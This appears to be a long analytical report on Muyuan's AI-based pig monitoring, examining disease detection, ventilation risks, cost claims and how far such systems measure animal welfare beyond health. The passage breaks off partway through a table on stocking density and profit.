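The example leaves out medicine, the space the piglet takes up and the chance that it grows slowly, all of which make saving it less attractive. Muyuan's feed costs are probably lower than those in Shandong, which makes saving the piglet more attractive. But at 2026 prices a farm has little financial reason to nurse a weak piglet, even if a camera finds it early.

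The farm also has a reason to kill a sick pig if it could infect others. Suppose a pig worth 400 yuan has a treatable disease but will infect five others before it recovers, at a cost of 100 yuan each. Killing it at once loses 400 yuan but avoids a loss of 500. Moving it to a separate pen is better than killing it or leaving it with the others, if the farm has a pen and someone has time to look after the pig there.

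African swine fever has no cure, so some Chinese farms test their pigs and remove the infected ones and their close contacts, a practice known in the trade as "pulling teeth". On these farms, an earlier alarm means that the pig that set it off is killed sooner, which gives the other pigs in the building a better chance of survival.

A sick pig that won't recover may suffer less if a trained worker kills it early than if nobody notices it for three days. How much less depends on the method and the worker's skill, and it isn't clear how Muyuan's staff kill pigs.

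Whoever makes the decision needs to examine the pig first. In the earlier example, where 15 percent of alarms were right, killing every flagged pig would kill more than five healthy pigs for each sick one.

### Filtered air and automatic climate control

Muyuan also tries to keep infections out with its air filters. Daxiang News reports that the air inside the Zhengzhou pig houses is almost as clean as in an operating theatre. That is plausible for the air as it enters, but hard to believe of the air around the pigs, which produce plenty of dust and bacteria.

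A filter works only on the air that passes through it. If 1 percent of the incoming air leaks in around doors and joints, the share of outside particles that gets in is:

share entering = leak + (1 − leak) × share that the filter lets through

If 1 percent of the air leaks around a filter that stops 99.9 percent of particles, about 1.1 percent of the particles still get in (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001). About 91 percent of that contamination comes through the leak, so a better filter would hardly help. Air filters also can't stop a virus carried in on a boot. Singh (2026), in *The Sow Barn's Missing Hands*, cites an analysis by the campaign group GRAIN, which argues that many of the largest African swine fever outbreaks began in modern industrial farms with the best biosecurity.

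Filters also make ventilation harder, because fans have to pull air through dense material that gradually clogs. The air flow matters because it carries away the pigs' heat. Ignoring heat that escapes through the walls:

temperature rise (°C) = heat from the pigs (watts) ÷ (1,200 × air flow in cubic metres per second)

The 1,200 is roughly the number of joules needed to warm a cubic metre of air by one degree. Suppose 600 finishing pigs each give off 130 watts of heat, or 78,000 watts in total. Keeping the room within 3 degrees of the incoming air takes about 22 cubic metres of air per second. If someone sets the fans to half that rate, the room is 6 degrees warmer than the incoming air. On a 30-degree day, that raises the room from 33 to 36 degrees, which can turn discomfort into dangerous heat stress because pigs hardly sweat.

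In winter, running the fans fast chills young piglets, while running them slowly saves heating but lets moisture and ammonia build up, and ammonia irritates the lungs. The right speed changes with the weather, the pigs' weight and the state of the filters, so it makes sense to control the fans automatically. A good controller can protect more pigs than a robot that looks for disease, because it adjusts the air for every pig in the room before any of them is ill.

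If the fans stop completely, staff have very little time to respond. In a room of 2,400 cubic metres, the same 600 pigs would at first warm the air by more than a degree a minute, though the walls and floor would absorb some of the heat. In 2020, when Covid-19 closed slaughterhouses, some American producers killed unwanted pigs by turning off the ventilation and adding heat. A sealed building therefore needs backup power, spare fans and an alarm that doesn't depend on the main controller. Opening the windows would also help, but would let in unfiltered air.

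### The 12 billion yuan mistake

Li and Li attribute a loss of 12 billion yuan to two errors in climate-control settings. That is about three-quarters of Muyuan's 2025 net profit of 15.8 billion yuan. Li and Li do not say when the errors happened or describe them.

Muyuan's annual report shows only one net loss between 2021 and 2025, of 4.2 billion yuan in 2023. It is therefore unlikely that the whole 12 billion yuan loss fell in one recent year and pushed the company into the red. The loss could have been spread over several years or offset by profits elsewhere, or the figure may include income that Muyuan expected but never earned.

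The number of pigs affected is unknown and hard to estimate from the 12 billion yuan figure. That sum would buy 9.6 million full-grown pigs at the average price in the first half of 2026, but fewer at the much higher prices of some earlier years. The pigs also need not have died, since poor air makes pigs grow more slowly and catch more infections. An extra cost of 1 yuan per kilogram on 100 million pigs would come to the same sum. A mixture of deaths, disease and slow growth is more likely than millions of pigs suffocating.

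A loss of 12 billion yuan can't have come from only a few buildings. The roughly 50,000 growing pigs in a Neixiang building would be worth about 62 million yuan if they were all ready for slaughter, so Muyuan would have to lose all the growing pigs in about 190 such buildings to reach that total. Muyuan must have used the wrong settings in many places, kept them for a long time, or both.

Standardisation creates this kind of risk. If the managers of 1,000 farms each choose their own settings, and each farm has a 1 percent chance of a serious error in a given year, about 10 farms suffer each year. If head office chooses one setting for all of them, with the same 1 percent chance of error, the long-run average is still 10 farms a year, but all 1,000 fail together in one year out of every 100, on average, and none fail in the other years.

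Central control can still be safer, because a company can hire better engineers than a single farm and can test their work. If head office tried each new setting on 10 farms first, and the trial exposed 90 percent of serious errors, the average would fall to about one farm a year. The trial would have to include a hot summer and a cold winter to catch errors that matter only in such weather.

Muyuan's annual sustainability report, *環境、社會及治理（ESG）報告 2025 年度* (2026), identifies a related risk in the company's heavy dependence on smart systems, because a fault, a software flaw or an attack could halt production. Such a failure could also leave pigs in a building without ventilation.

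### Whether deaths and antibiotic use have fallen

Gao Tong told the Beijing conference that AI had reduced deaths and antibiotic use at Muyuan. Lim's account of the speech contains no figures for either. Checking the claim would require several years of data from farms with and without the technology, showing the share of pigs that die at each stage of life and the milligrams of antibiotics used per kilogram of pig.

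A related figure has improved. Wang Zhiyuan reports that the number of piglets Muyuan weans per sow per year rose from 26.7 to 28.3, a gain of 6 percent. Three things determine it:

piglets weaned per sow per year = litters per year × piglets born alive per litter × share surviving to weaning

Suppose that Muyuan's sows have 2.3 litters a year and that 12 percent of piglets used to die before weaning. If better survival explained the whole gain, the death rate would have had to fall to under 7 percent. But breeding sows to bear 0.8 more live piglets per litter would have the same effect with no change in the death rate.

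Culling the least productive sows would also raise the average. Muyuan cut its breeding herd from 3.62 million sows in early 2025 to 3.11 million in June 2026, according to Wang Zhiyuan. If the half million sows it removed had weaned about 17 piglets a year each, removing them would alone have raised the average from 26.7 to 28.3. All of these causes probably contributed. The figure counts piglets only up to weaning, so it does not cover the nursery and finishing pens.

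Even if deaths were shown to have fallen, it would be hard to credit the robots, because Muyuan made many other changes at the same time. Its annual report describes air filters, climate control and patrol robots as parts of the same new pig houses. It also mentions a 6 billion yuan programme to breed healthier pigs and the "SkyNet Project" to eliminate diseases from its herds, which would prevent more illness than detecting a virus two days sooner.

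Timing can also mislead. African swine fever killed so many pigs after 2018 that almost any later year looks good compared with the worst of the epidemic. Similarly, if a farm that normally loses about 8 percent of its pigs loses 12 percent in a bad year and then buys a monitoring system, its losses will probably fall the next year even if the system does nothing.

Staff also affect pig health. The DoNews column suggests that an outstanding farm manager's judgment can decide whether tens of thousands of pigs live or die each year. If Muyuan sent its best managers to its newest buildings, the pigs there would be healthier even without robots.

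Some evidence comes from outside the company. Singh cites a review of robotics on pig farms, which reports that image recognition has lowered piglet mortality by about 3 percent. It is unclear whether this means a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. If 10 percent of piglets normally die, a relative fall of 3 percent lowers the rate to 9.7 percent and saves three piglets per thousand, while a fall of 3 percentage points lowers it to 7 percent and saves thirty. We could infer little about a patrol robot in a finishing pen from either result, because many newborn piglets die from crushing or cold, which call for different equipment.

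Muyuan could settle the question with a trial. It would install the same filters and climate controls everywhere, then choose at random which batches also get robots and cough monitors. Suppose that 4 percent of finishing pigs normally die and the monitoring cuts this to 3 percent. A standard calculation gives the number of pigs needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference:

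pigs per group = 7.84 × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 5,300

Pigs in the same batch share air and infections, so their deaths aren't independent. If differences between batches account for 1 percent of the variation in deaths, a trial with batches of 600 needs about seven times as many animals as it would if deaths were independent. Each group would need 37,000 pigs, or 62 batches. Few farms could run a trial that large, but the Zhengzhou site alone has enough pigs for 1,000 batches. The same trial could measure antibiotic use at little extra cost.

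### Costs and staff

Muyuan publishes far more about its production costs than about its pigs' death rates. Liu Genyue, the algorithm engineer, cited falling costs to Daxiang News as proof that the company's technology works. He said the full cost of producing a kilogram of pig was 15.7 yuan in 2022, 14 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and 11.5 in August 2026.

Cheaper feed explains a good part of the fall in Muyuan's costs. *High-tech Hog Companies* reports that the average price of pig feed in China dropped by about 15 percent between October 2022 and mid-2025. Feed makes up 55 to 65 percent of the cost of raising pigs, according to Muyuan's annual report. A 15 percent drop would have saved Muyuan 1.3 to 1.5 yuan per kilogram, more than a third of the 3.7 yuan by which its cost fell from 2022 to 2025.

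Muyuan has also changed what it feeds its pigs and how it breeds them. Wang Zhiyuan says soybean meal, an expensive ingredient, makes up 5.7 percent of the company's feed, compared with an industry average of 13 percent. Wang credits this and the company's own breeding system for much of its cost advantage. Better health may also have contributed, because when a pig dies at 100 kilograms, the company has already spent most of the cost of feeding it and can't recover that money by selling the pig.

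Muyuan wants to cut its costs further. Xu (2026), in *牧原股份今年上半年归母净利润预亏超57亿元*, reports that by the end of May it had achieved 323 yuan of a planned saving of 600 yuan per pig. Yang (2026), in *牧原股份上半年净亏60.78亿元*, reports that it plans to reach an average cost of 11.5 yuan per kilogram this year. Muyuan lost 6.08 billion yuan in six months, so it has a strong reason to prevent disease where prevention saves more than it costs, but that reason doesn't extend to treating each pig that falls ill.

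Saving labour is a weaker motive than it may seem. Muyuan's workforce shrank from 133,642 at the end of 2024 to about 127,550 a year later, while its sales rose from 71.6 million pigs to 78 million. Sales per employee therefore rose 14 percent, from 536 pigs to 611. The workforce figures include slaughterhouse and office staff, and Muyuan slaughtered more than twice as many pigs in 2025 as in 2024, so output per farm worker may have risen by more.

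Multiplying staff numbers by average pay gives a labour cost of about 234 yuan per pig in 2024 and 215 yuan in 2025. The 19-yuan saving is 0.16 yuan per kilogram, only about 8 percent of that year's fall in cost of 2 yuan per kilogram. By comparison, Gao told the conference that even a 1 percent improvement in how efficiently pigs turn feed into weight brings a big benefit. At the Shandong feed cost, that improvement would save Muyuan around 750 million yuan a year.

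Difficulty finding workers may be a stronger reason to use robots than the cost of wages. According to a study Singh cites, China's agricultural labour force fell from 391 million in 1991 to 177 million in 2020, and about 61 percent of those who remained were over 50. A company that struggles to hire might want machines in its pig houses even if they saved no wages.

Having fewer workers per pig can harm the animals if the alarms miss problems those workers would have noticed. Singh describes a 2019 visit to a Dutch pig farm whose manager could tell from twenty paces that a pig was off its feed. The manager said that a newly installed sensor system flagged about a tenth of the problems he could detect by ear, and that checking its false alarms had taken him half a Sunday. This is one man's impression of older equipment, but he still had time to walk through the barn and check, which a worker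 with more pigs to watch might not.

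## What measuring welfare would require

According to Species Unite's story, Muyuan's system tracks health but not welfare. Testing that claim requires a list of what welfare includes. Animal scientists commonly use two such lists. The Five Domains model is a framework for judging an animal's situation, and Welfare Quality is a protocol for scoring a farm during a visit.

### The Five Domains and Welfare Quality

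David Mellor and Cam Reid proposed the Five Domains model in New Zealand in 1994 to judge how experiments affected laboratory animals. Others have since applied it to farms and zoos. The first four domains are nutrition, environment, health and behaviour. The fifth is the animal's mental state, which the assessor infers from the other four. A cold draught, for example, counts under environment, and the discomfort it causes counts under mental state. *The 2020 Five Domains Model* (Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020) widened the behaviour domain to include how animals interact with people.

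Assessors using the model grade harm from A (none) to E (very severe) and grade opportunities for pleasant experiences separately. They use letters instead of numbers because an average of numbers would look more precise than the judgments behind it and would let a good diet cancel out chronic pain.

Muyuan's annual sustainability report, *環境、社會及治理（ESG）報告* (2026), refers to the freedom to express natural behaviour and freedom from fear and sorrow. These phrases resemble the Five Freedoms, which British government advisers drew up in 1979. The Five Freedoms mostly list harms that a farm should prevent, so a pig could have nearly all five freedoms and still have little to enjoy.

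Welfare Quality came out of a research project that the European Union funded, and its protocol for pigs appeared in 2009. A trained assessor spends most of a day on the farm, examines a sample of the animals and scores 12 criteria under four principles:

| Principle | Criteria | What the assessor checks in growing pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Good feeding | No prolonged hunger or thirst | Thin pigs, working drinkers |
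| Good housing | Comfortable rest, comfortable temperature, ease of movement | Swellings on the legs, panting or shivering, floor space |
| Good health | No injuries, no disease, no pain from procedures | Wounds, bitten tails, coughing, castration, tail docking |
| Appropriate behaviour | Social behaviour, other natural behaviour, good relations with people, positive emotional state | Fighting, exploring, fear of people, general mood |

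To judge mood, the assessor watches the pigs for up to 20 minutes and marks on a line how well each of 20 words, such as "relaxed", "bored" or "playful", describes them.

The protocol limits how far a strong result can make up for a weak one. To be graded "acceptable", the second-lowest of four grades, a farm must score above 10 out of 100 on every principle and above 20 on at least three. A farm that scores 90 for feeding, 90 for health, 15 for housing and 15 for behaviour averages 52.5 but gets the lowest grade, because only two of its scores are above 20. Raising its health score to 100 wouldn't change that grade.

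### Where Muyuan's data fit

According to Muyuan's sustainability report, the robots run on rails in each unit of the pig house and carry thermal imagers as well as cameras and microphones. They measure the pigs' surface temperature, mark pigs that seem abnormal and send an alert. Muyuan therefore tries to pick out individual pigs, although marking a pig in an image is much easier than following it for weeks.

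| Domain | What Muyuan measures | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | Feed intake | Hunger |
| Environment | Temperature and other aspects of the indoor climate | Space, comfort of the floor, material to root in |
| Health | Coughs, surface temperature, images of pigs and dung, medical history | Possibly lameness and wounds |
| Behaviour | Posture, feeding and unspecified "behaviours" | Possibly rooting, play, fighting and tail biting |
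| Mental state | No known measure on the farms | Pain, fear, boredom, pleasure |

Health has the best coverage. This matches the company's priorities, since Eastmoney describes veterinary health management as a core use of the model Muyuan is building with Alibaba.

The temperature readings in the environment row give some information about welfare even when no pig is ill, because pigs suffer in the heat long before it makes them sick. The same is true of ammonia, which stings their eyes and airways.

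Feeding data measures only part of nutrition, because it doesn't show whether a pig is still hungry. Farmers restrict how much pregnant sows eat, because sows that eat freely become too fat and have trouble giving birth. A feeder can record that a sow finished her ration, but she may have finished it in 15 minutes and stayed hungry for the rest of the day.

Behaviour is the hardest domain to judge. Lim presents the whole system as a way to strengthen animal welfare, but the known uses of the behaviour data that Gao Tong mentioned are all for finding illness. Muyuan's Hu Yiyong told Li and Li that the pigs enjoy nutritious meals, filtered water, purified air and air-conditioned rooms. These belong to the nutrition and environment domains, and he listed nothing that gives the pigs something to do.

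The advocate's statement is too sweeping, because a pig with healthy lungs in a cool room is better off than one that is coughing in a hot room. Muyuan also reports that its antibiotic use fell 24.3 percent from 2024 to 2025, which may reflect healthier pigs, stricter prescribing or both. On the public evidence, the system tracks health and some physical comfort, records a little behaviour, and doesn't measure how the pigs feel.

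### A sow that cannot turn round

Suppose, for example, that a pregnant sow is warm, eats all her feed and has no cough, but lives in a gestation crate, a metal stall for one animal. She can stand up and lie down, but she can't turn round. Humane World for Animals' *The Business Case for Preimplantation Group Housing Systems* (2023) gives the typical crate size as 0.6 by 2.1 metres and describes crates as still the main housing for breeding sows worldwide.

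| Signal | Reading | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Room temperature | 20°C | No |
| Skin temperature | Similar to her neighbours' | No |
| Feed | Finishes her ration | No |
| Coughing | None | No |
| Posture | Lies down for most of the day, as usual | No |
| Ability to turn round | Not measured | No |

An alarm goes off when a sow's readings differ from her own past readings or from those of the animals around her. If she has been in a crate since the system began recording her, and her neighbours are crated too, the software treats confinement as normal and raises no alarm about it. More accurate sensors would not change this, because the readings are already correct.

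A sow kept in a crate whenever she is pregnant could spend most of her life there. At 2.3 litters a year and 114 days per pregnancy, she is pregnant for about 262 days a year, or 72 percent of the time. *Leading the way* (2018), which is about pig producers that have stopped using these crates, links this confinement to acute physical and psychological stress.

A Welfare Quality assessor would record the crate under "ease of movement" and look for sows that bite the bars or chew with nothing in their mouths. Sows often repeat these movements for hours when they are hungry and confined. Developers could train a camera system to recognise bar biting, but only if someone labelled it as a problem and not as ordinary activity.

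Letting sows out of stalls to live in groups could produce more health alarms, because sows fight when they first meet and strong ones may take food from weak ones. The American Veterinary Medical Association's *Literature review on the welfare implications of Gestation sow housing* (2024) finds advantages and disadvantages in stalls, group pens and free-range systems. A farm that relied on wounds and missed meals to measure welfare might conclude that its sows had been better off in stalls.

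Good design can reduce the fighting. Compassion in World Farming's *China case study group housing for sows* describes a Chinese farm that gives each sow 3.5 square metres, almost three times the area of a crate. Staff add straw every day and watch for fights when they mix the animals. The farm reports average rates of lameness and death of 1 to 2 percent a year. These are its own figures, but they suggest sows can stay healthy in group housing.

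### What is known about Muyuan's housing

It is unclear whether Muyuan's sows live in crates. Its sustainability report describes keeping pigs in reasonably sized groups with "ample" space to explore, but the passage gives no floor area and doesn't mention sows. Xinhua reported that the Zhengzhou breeding centre has 60 core herds with 144 farrowing pens each, or 8,640 in total. The Chinese word for these pens doesn't indicate whether a sow can turn round in them.

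Muyuan's own quality-control officers also check its farms against an animal welfare module from GLOBALG.A.P., an international farm certification scheme, and the company mentions third-party certification as well. But the module's name refers to pigs and finishers (pigs being fattened for slaughter), so a good result may show little about how pregnant sows live.

Outside reviewers have seen little evidence about the welfare of Muyuan's pigs. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to businesses, has financed Muyuan since 2010. In a review that year, IFC noted that Muyuan referred to European Union standards on housing, feeding and transport but had no formal policy of doing so. EU rules now require farms to keep sows in groups for most of pregnancy, but this didn't apply to all farms until 2013. A company could therefore have followed EU standards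 in 2010 and still kept sows in crates throughout pregnancy.

Ten years later, IFC staff visited two working Muyuan farms before making another loan. IFC's *Muyuan ASF* (2020) explains that disease precautions kept them out of any building with live pigs, so they watched from outside using closed-circuit television and interviewed the managers. The precautions were reasonable during an epidemic of African swine fever, but a lender that sees only what the company's cameras show is poorly placed to assess the housing.

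Muyuan probably uses crates for at least part of the breeding cycle, since this is normal practice in China. Compassion in World Farming's *The concerning rise of multi-storey pig farms in China* (2023) describes multi-storey farms as typically barren and crowded, with sows kept in stalls during pregnancy and in farrowing crates while nursing. This is a campaign group's account of the whole sector, not an inspection of Muyuan.

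Qinglian Food, another Chinese producer, told Pig Progress that it was the first in the country to announce an end to gestation crates, with a deadline of 2025. If that is true, Muyuan had not made such a promise before Qinglian did. Even on Qinglian's model farm, sows joined a group only 30 days after insemination, so "group housing" can still include a month in a stall.

Whether Muyuan docks piglets' tails is also undocumented. Farms cut off part of the tail so that other pigs are less likely to bite it later. According to World Animal Protection, farmers worldwide raised more than 1.2 billion pigs for slaughter in 2018, and most of them went through at least one painful procedure, such as docking, castration or teeth clipping. This makes docking at Muyuan plausible but doesn't prove it.

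An auditor with a tape measure and a checklist could answer these questions without AI by recording the size of the pens, the type of floor, the number of crates, the state of the tails and whether the pigs have anything to root in. Muyuan could publish the results without letting outsiders into the building. Faunalytics' *Corporate Animal Welfare Disclosures In China* points out that such disclosure is voluntary there.

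Software could keep some of these records up to date:

floor area per pig = area of the pen ÷ number of pigs in it

A pen of 24 square metres with 30 pigs gives each pig 0.8 square metres. The EU minimum is 0.65 square metres for a pig of 85 to 110 kilograms and 1.0 for a heavier one. The pen would meet the standard until the pigs passed 110 kilograms, shortly before the usual Chinese slaughter weight of about 120. A robot that can count and weigh pigs could send an alert when the pen stops meeting the standard.

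Muyuan has strategic sustainability targets for water use, greenhouse gases, biogas, supplier training and other areas, but not for animal welfare. Under animal welfare, Muyuan lists the risk that people might mistake its closed, highly automated farms for inhumane ones and buy less of its pork. Figures for floor space and crates would help the public judge whether the farms are humane.

### Tail biting, fighting and play

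Cameras can show how a pig behaves within the limits described in its housing records. Much of the research has focused on tail biting because it is painful, costly and hard to predict. Pigs may start biting when they have nothing to root in, the pen is crowded or stuffy, or they have to compete for food, and others join in once a tail bleeds.

Pigs tend to hold their tails low before an outbreak of tail biting. D'Eath, Jack and colleagues used 3D cameras to detect low tails in *Automatic early warning of tail biting in pigs* (2018). They raised 23 groups of 29 pigs with undocked tails in typical commercial conditions, and 15 of the groups had outbreaks. The share of low tails was higher one week before an outbreak than two weeks before.

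The software was fairly poor at judging a single tail. It recognised 88.4 percent of low tails, but it also classified about a third of the other tails as low (its specificity was 66.8 percent). It can still detect a trend in a group:

share reported low = 0.884 × true share low + 0.332 × true share not low

If 20 percent of the tails are actually low, the software reports 44 percent. If the true share doubles to 40 percent, it reports 55 percent. Both reported figures are too high, but the increase is still a useful warning if the software's error rates stay constant.

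The share of low tails also rose after the researchers moved pigs to a new pen, which suggests that low tails reflect several kinds of stress. That makes them less useful for predicting tail biting but perhaps more useful as a general measure of welfare.

Docking pigs' tails weakens the warning signal this method relies on, because a short stump gives the camera much less to see. Farms that leave tails whole also have more need of a warning. If Muyuan docks its pigs' tails, it can't simply add this method to its robots.

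Newer systems are designed to recognise interactions between pigs. Norton's 2026 conference presentation describes software that represents each pig by a tilted rectangle, a posture and a set of points on its body. The software is meant to detect feeding, drinking, one-to-one fights, tail biting and displacement, where one pig pushes another out of its place. Norton chose these behaviours partly because they affect welfare, health and productivity, and partly because researchers have already defined them clearly.

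That choice is sensible, but it leaves out pigs' pleasant experiences. Young pigs play by running, spinning and tossing their heads. They play less when they are cold, hungry or ill, so play is one of the better signs of good welfare. But it is hard to detect because it is brief and irregular, and a play fight can look much like a real one. Boredom is even harder to detect because a bored pig may lie still, as a contented pig does.

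Researchers have also begun to measure pigs' social lives. The University of Edinburgh's *Artificial intelligence supports pig welfare* describes a study by its Roslin Institute and the pig-breeding company PIC, which tracked how close pigs were to one another during social interactions. The groups became more structured over time, and some pigs became central to them. The university suggests that this knowledge could help reduce tail biting. But closeness doesn't necessarily show that two pigs like each other, since they may both like the same warm spot.

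Counts of behaviour also depend on the housing. A program that counts how often pigs root in straw will record zero whether the pigs ignore the straw or have none. If its baseline comes from barren pens, it will treat zero as healthy. Interpreting the count therefore requires a record of what the pen contains.

### Calls and faces

Other researchers try to detect feelings more directly. The largest study of pig calls, *Classification of pig calls produced from birth to slaughter* (Briefer, Sypherd and colleagues, 2022), used 7,414 calls from 411 pigs in situations that ranged from suckling and reunion to castration and the slaughterhouse. The researchers labelled each situation as positive or negative and trained a neural network to predict the label from a picture of the sound. It predicted the label with 91.5 percent accuracy and the type of situation with 81.5 percent accuracy.

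A simpler statistical method, which used a few measurements of each call, did much worse, separating positive from negative calls with 61.7 percent accuracy, compared with 50.5 percent for guessing. The neural network may have found emotional information that those measurements missed. But several research groups made the recordings in different places, so the network may also have learned to recognise a particular room's background noise or echo. A test on farms that contributed no recordings would help distinguish between these explanations.

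Calls also reveal some feelings better than others. A piglet screams when its mother lies on it, and an alarm could save it, but a sow that has spent three months in a crate may make no unusual sound.

Muyuan already has noise alarms in the pens where pigs wait for slaughter, to keep them calm and comfortable. It then stuns six to eight pigs at a time with 84 to 86 percent carbon dioxide, which it says prevents convulsions, screaming and pain before and during the cut that kills them. An unconscious pig will be quiet during the cut, but carbon dioxide at this strength irritates the airways and causes a feeling of suffocation in the seconds before the pig loses consciousness. A measurement of distress has to cover those seconds too.

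A two-year British trial is testing whether changes in hens' calls and activity give early warning of welfare problems. The egg company Noble Foods and two technology firms are recording birds on a free-range farm and in a barn, according to FarmingUK's *AI trial listens for early welfare warnings in laying hens* (2026). The partners say they don't yet know whether their device, which they have nicknamed the "Happy-o-Meter", gives reliable information.

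Work on pigs' facial expressions is at a similar stage. Hansen, Baxter and colleagues (2021), in *Towards facial expression recognition for on-farm welfare assessment in pigs*, trained a neural network to distinguish stressed from unstressed pigs. It was right more than 90 percent of the time for pigs that were not in its training data. This is a better test than using photographs of the same animals for both training and testing, but it doesn't show that the method works on another farm.

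Wang, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Altitude UAV-Based Recognition of Porcine Facial Expressions for Early Health Monitoring*, filmed 600 pigs in 50 pens from a drone. They selected 2,800 images and doubled the number by adding altered copies. Their best model scored 96.4 percent on a standard test of how accurately software locates and labels objects in images, which is impressive for small faces in a crowded pen. But the score measures agreement with the researchers' labels, so it can't show that a pig felt what its label implies. A drone overhead may also frighten pigs and change the expressions it records.

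### How researchers decide what a pig felt

Researchers can check a thermal camera's readings against a thermometer, but they have to infer a pig's feelings because no instrument measures them. Software trained on the labels researchers assign reproduces any mistakes in those labels.

In many studies, including the one by Briefer and colleagues, researchers label a pig's call as positive or negative based on the situation in which the pig made it. For example, they label calls during castration as negative because castration hurts. This is convincing for extreme events but less so for ordinary ones. A pig that meets a new group may be curious or afraid, and two pigs in the same pen may feel differently about the same thing.

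Even a small share of wrong labels matters. Suppose that the situation misleads the researchers about 10 percent of calls, and that the software's errors are independent of theirs. Software that matches the labels 91.5 percent of the time would then be right about the pig's feelings in:

0.915 × 0.90 + 0.085 × 0.10 ≈ 0.83, or 83 percent of cases

The second term covers the cases where two mistakes cancel out. If the researchers' labels were wrong 20 percent of the time, the result would be about 75 percent. More recordings labeled the same way wouldn't solve the problem.

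Stress hormones offer a partial check. Cortisol in a pig's saliva rises when the animal is frightened, but also when it exercises or gets excited. It is therefore a better measure of how aroused a pig is than of whether the experience is good or bad.

Testing the effect of painkillers gives stronger evidence. If piglets grimace after castration, and those given a painkiller grimace less, the expression probably has something to do with pain. Choice tests can provide similar evidence about other feelings. For example, a pig that repeatedly pushes a heavy door to reach straw shows how much it wants the straw.

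Human observers are quicker, but their expectations affect what they see. In *Observer bias in animal behaviour research*, Tuyttens and colleagues (2014) had students score the same video twice with different background information. When the students believed the pigs had been bred to be sociable, they recorded a higher proportion of friendly interactions. People who label images for software should therefore not know which pigs had been given straw or a painkiller, or had been stressed that morning.

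The shortage of good labels affects the whole field. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) warns that veterinary data are often inconsistent, fragmented and specific to one species, and that these flaws matter most when AI informs decisions such as whether an animal is in pain. A model trained on the faces of piglets after castration may not detect pain in a lame sow.

### How many systems have passed an outside test

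Few commercial products have been externally validated, meaning that they passed a test on animals other than those used to develop them. *A systematic review on validated precision livestock farming technologies for pig production* (Gómez et al., 2021) found 83 products on the market, of which only about four (5 percent) had been validated this way. It also found 111 studies that tested a technology against a sign of welfare in the animals themselves, but only about eight of these (7 percent) used a different population of pigs from the one used in development.

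The studies mostly measured activity, posture, feeding, drinking, physical condition or health. Gómez and colleagues name the lack of technology for assessing good or bad feelings as an important gap. Cameras and neural networks have improved a great deal in the five years since their review, but Foris and colleagues (2025) still describe earlier attempts to automate welfare assessment as mostly concerned with the environment, production and health. Muyuan's system also focuses mainly on these.

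Muyuan could cheaply test whether its system measures more than that by giving straw or another rooting material to half the pens in a building and keeping the feed, air and number of pigs the same. Outside assessors would score the pigs with Welfare Quality, using video if disease rules kept them out, and Muyuan would compare their scores with the system's readings. If the assessors found more exploring and fewer bitten tails in the pens with straw but the system's readings showed no difference, the system would be missing a part of welfare that matters to pigs.

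## Whether monitoring helps the animals or the industry

Monitoring only pigs' health could still do them a lot of good, because illness is painful. The dispute is over how farms will use the monitoring. Supporters expect fewer sick animals and better records of how they live, while critics expect cheaper pork from pens that stay as bare as before and may become more crowded.

### The case for monitoring

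A pig with pneumonia runs a fever and struggles to breathe. If an alarm brings effective treatment two days sooner, the pig suffers less, whatever the farm's motive. This is important because of the scale of disease on Chinese farms. The American Society of Animal Science (ASAS, 2026) puts deaths from the 2018 African swine fever outbreak at 43.46 million pigs.

Workers on a large farm can't look for illness carefully enough on their own. A worker who spends four hours a day looking at 3,000 pigs has less than five seconds for each. Early signs of pain can be as slight as pinned ears or a higher squeal, according to Payne.

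Muyuan's president, Gao Tong, makes this argument, and many animal scientists agree with him. Daniel Berckmans, who has worked on the technology for decades, argues in *Precision livestock farming* that continuous monitoring gives farmers and vets objective data. Farmers Weekly's *Stockmanship still vital amid rise in artificial intelligence* describes a survey of 300 livestock farmers in Britain and Ireland, in which 42 percent used smart technology and 76 percent of those users said it had improved animal health and welfare. The survey relied on the opinions of farmers who had paid for the equipment and did not measure the animals' health or welfare directly.

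In *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?* (2021), Marian Dawkins, an emeritus professor of animal behaviour at Oxford, defines good welfare as animals being healthy and having what they want. She expects monitoring to improve health and to pay for itself, because healthy animals are less likely to die or need medicine.

Computers could also help with the second half of the definition. Software could run choice tests for months, recording what animals prefer and how hard they work for it. Some experimental systems let animals control their own lighting. Dawkins suggests that contented animals may have stronger immune systems, which would make this side of welfare profitable too, but says this hypothesis urgently needs research.

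The last argument for monitoring is that it records what happens between assessors' visits, which may come only once a year. Constance Li, who co-founded a nonprofit for farmed animals, argues in *The Next Revolution in Animal Agriculture* that continuous data could let welfare labels report, for instance, whether hens actually go outside, not just whether the barn has a door. The Dutch pork company Vion already gives slaughterhouse footage to the AI4Animals project, whose software looks for pigs that lag behind, which may be injured, and for signs of consciousness after stunning. The software saves the clips so that Vion can correct any problems.

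### Treating pneumonia and giving pigs space

Profit and welfare agree most clearly when a pig has a treatable illness. Take a pig that catches pneumonia close to slaughter weight, when it has already eaten most of its feed. Assume that early treatment costs 15 yuan, and that without it the pig would end up 4 kilograms lighter and have a 3-percentage-point higher risk of dying. At 10.4 yuan per kilogram, Muyuan's average price in the first half of 2026:

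benefit of early treatment = 4 × 10.4 + 0.03 × 120 × 10.4 ≈ 79 yuan

The farm gains 64 yuan and the pig avoids several days of fever. On these assumptions, treatment is profitable at any price above about 2 yuan per kilogram, so even an owner who cared only about money would want the pig treated.

Giving each pig more space means fewer pigs fit in a pen. A pen of 24 square metres holds 30 pigs at 0.8 square metres each, or 24 pigs at 1 square metre each. That is a fifth fewer pigs, so each would have to bring in 25 percent more money to keep the total the same.

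Monitoring can also change which number of pigs is most profitable. In this invented example, a pig's earnings are what remains after feed and other costs that rise with the number of animals:

| Pigs in the pen | Space per pig | Earnings without monitoring | Earnings with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.00 m² | 24 × 210 = 5,040 yuan | 24 × 212 = 5,088 yuan |
| 30 | 0.80 m² | 30 × 200 = 6,000 yuan | 30 × 205 = 6,150 yuan |
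| 36 | 0.67 m² | 36 × 160 = 5,760 yuan | 36 × 180 = 6,480 yuan |

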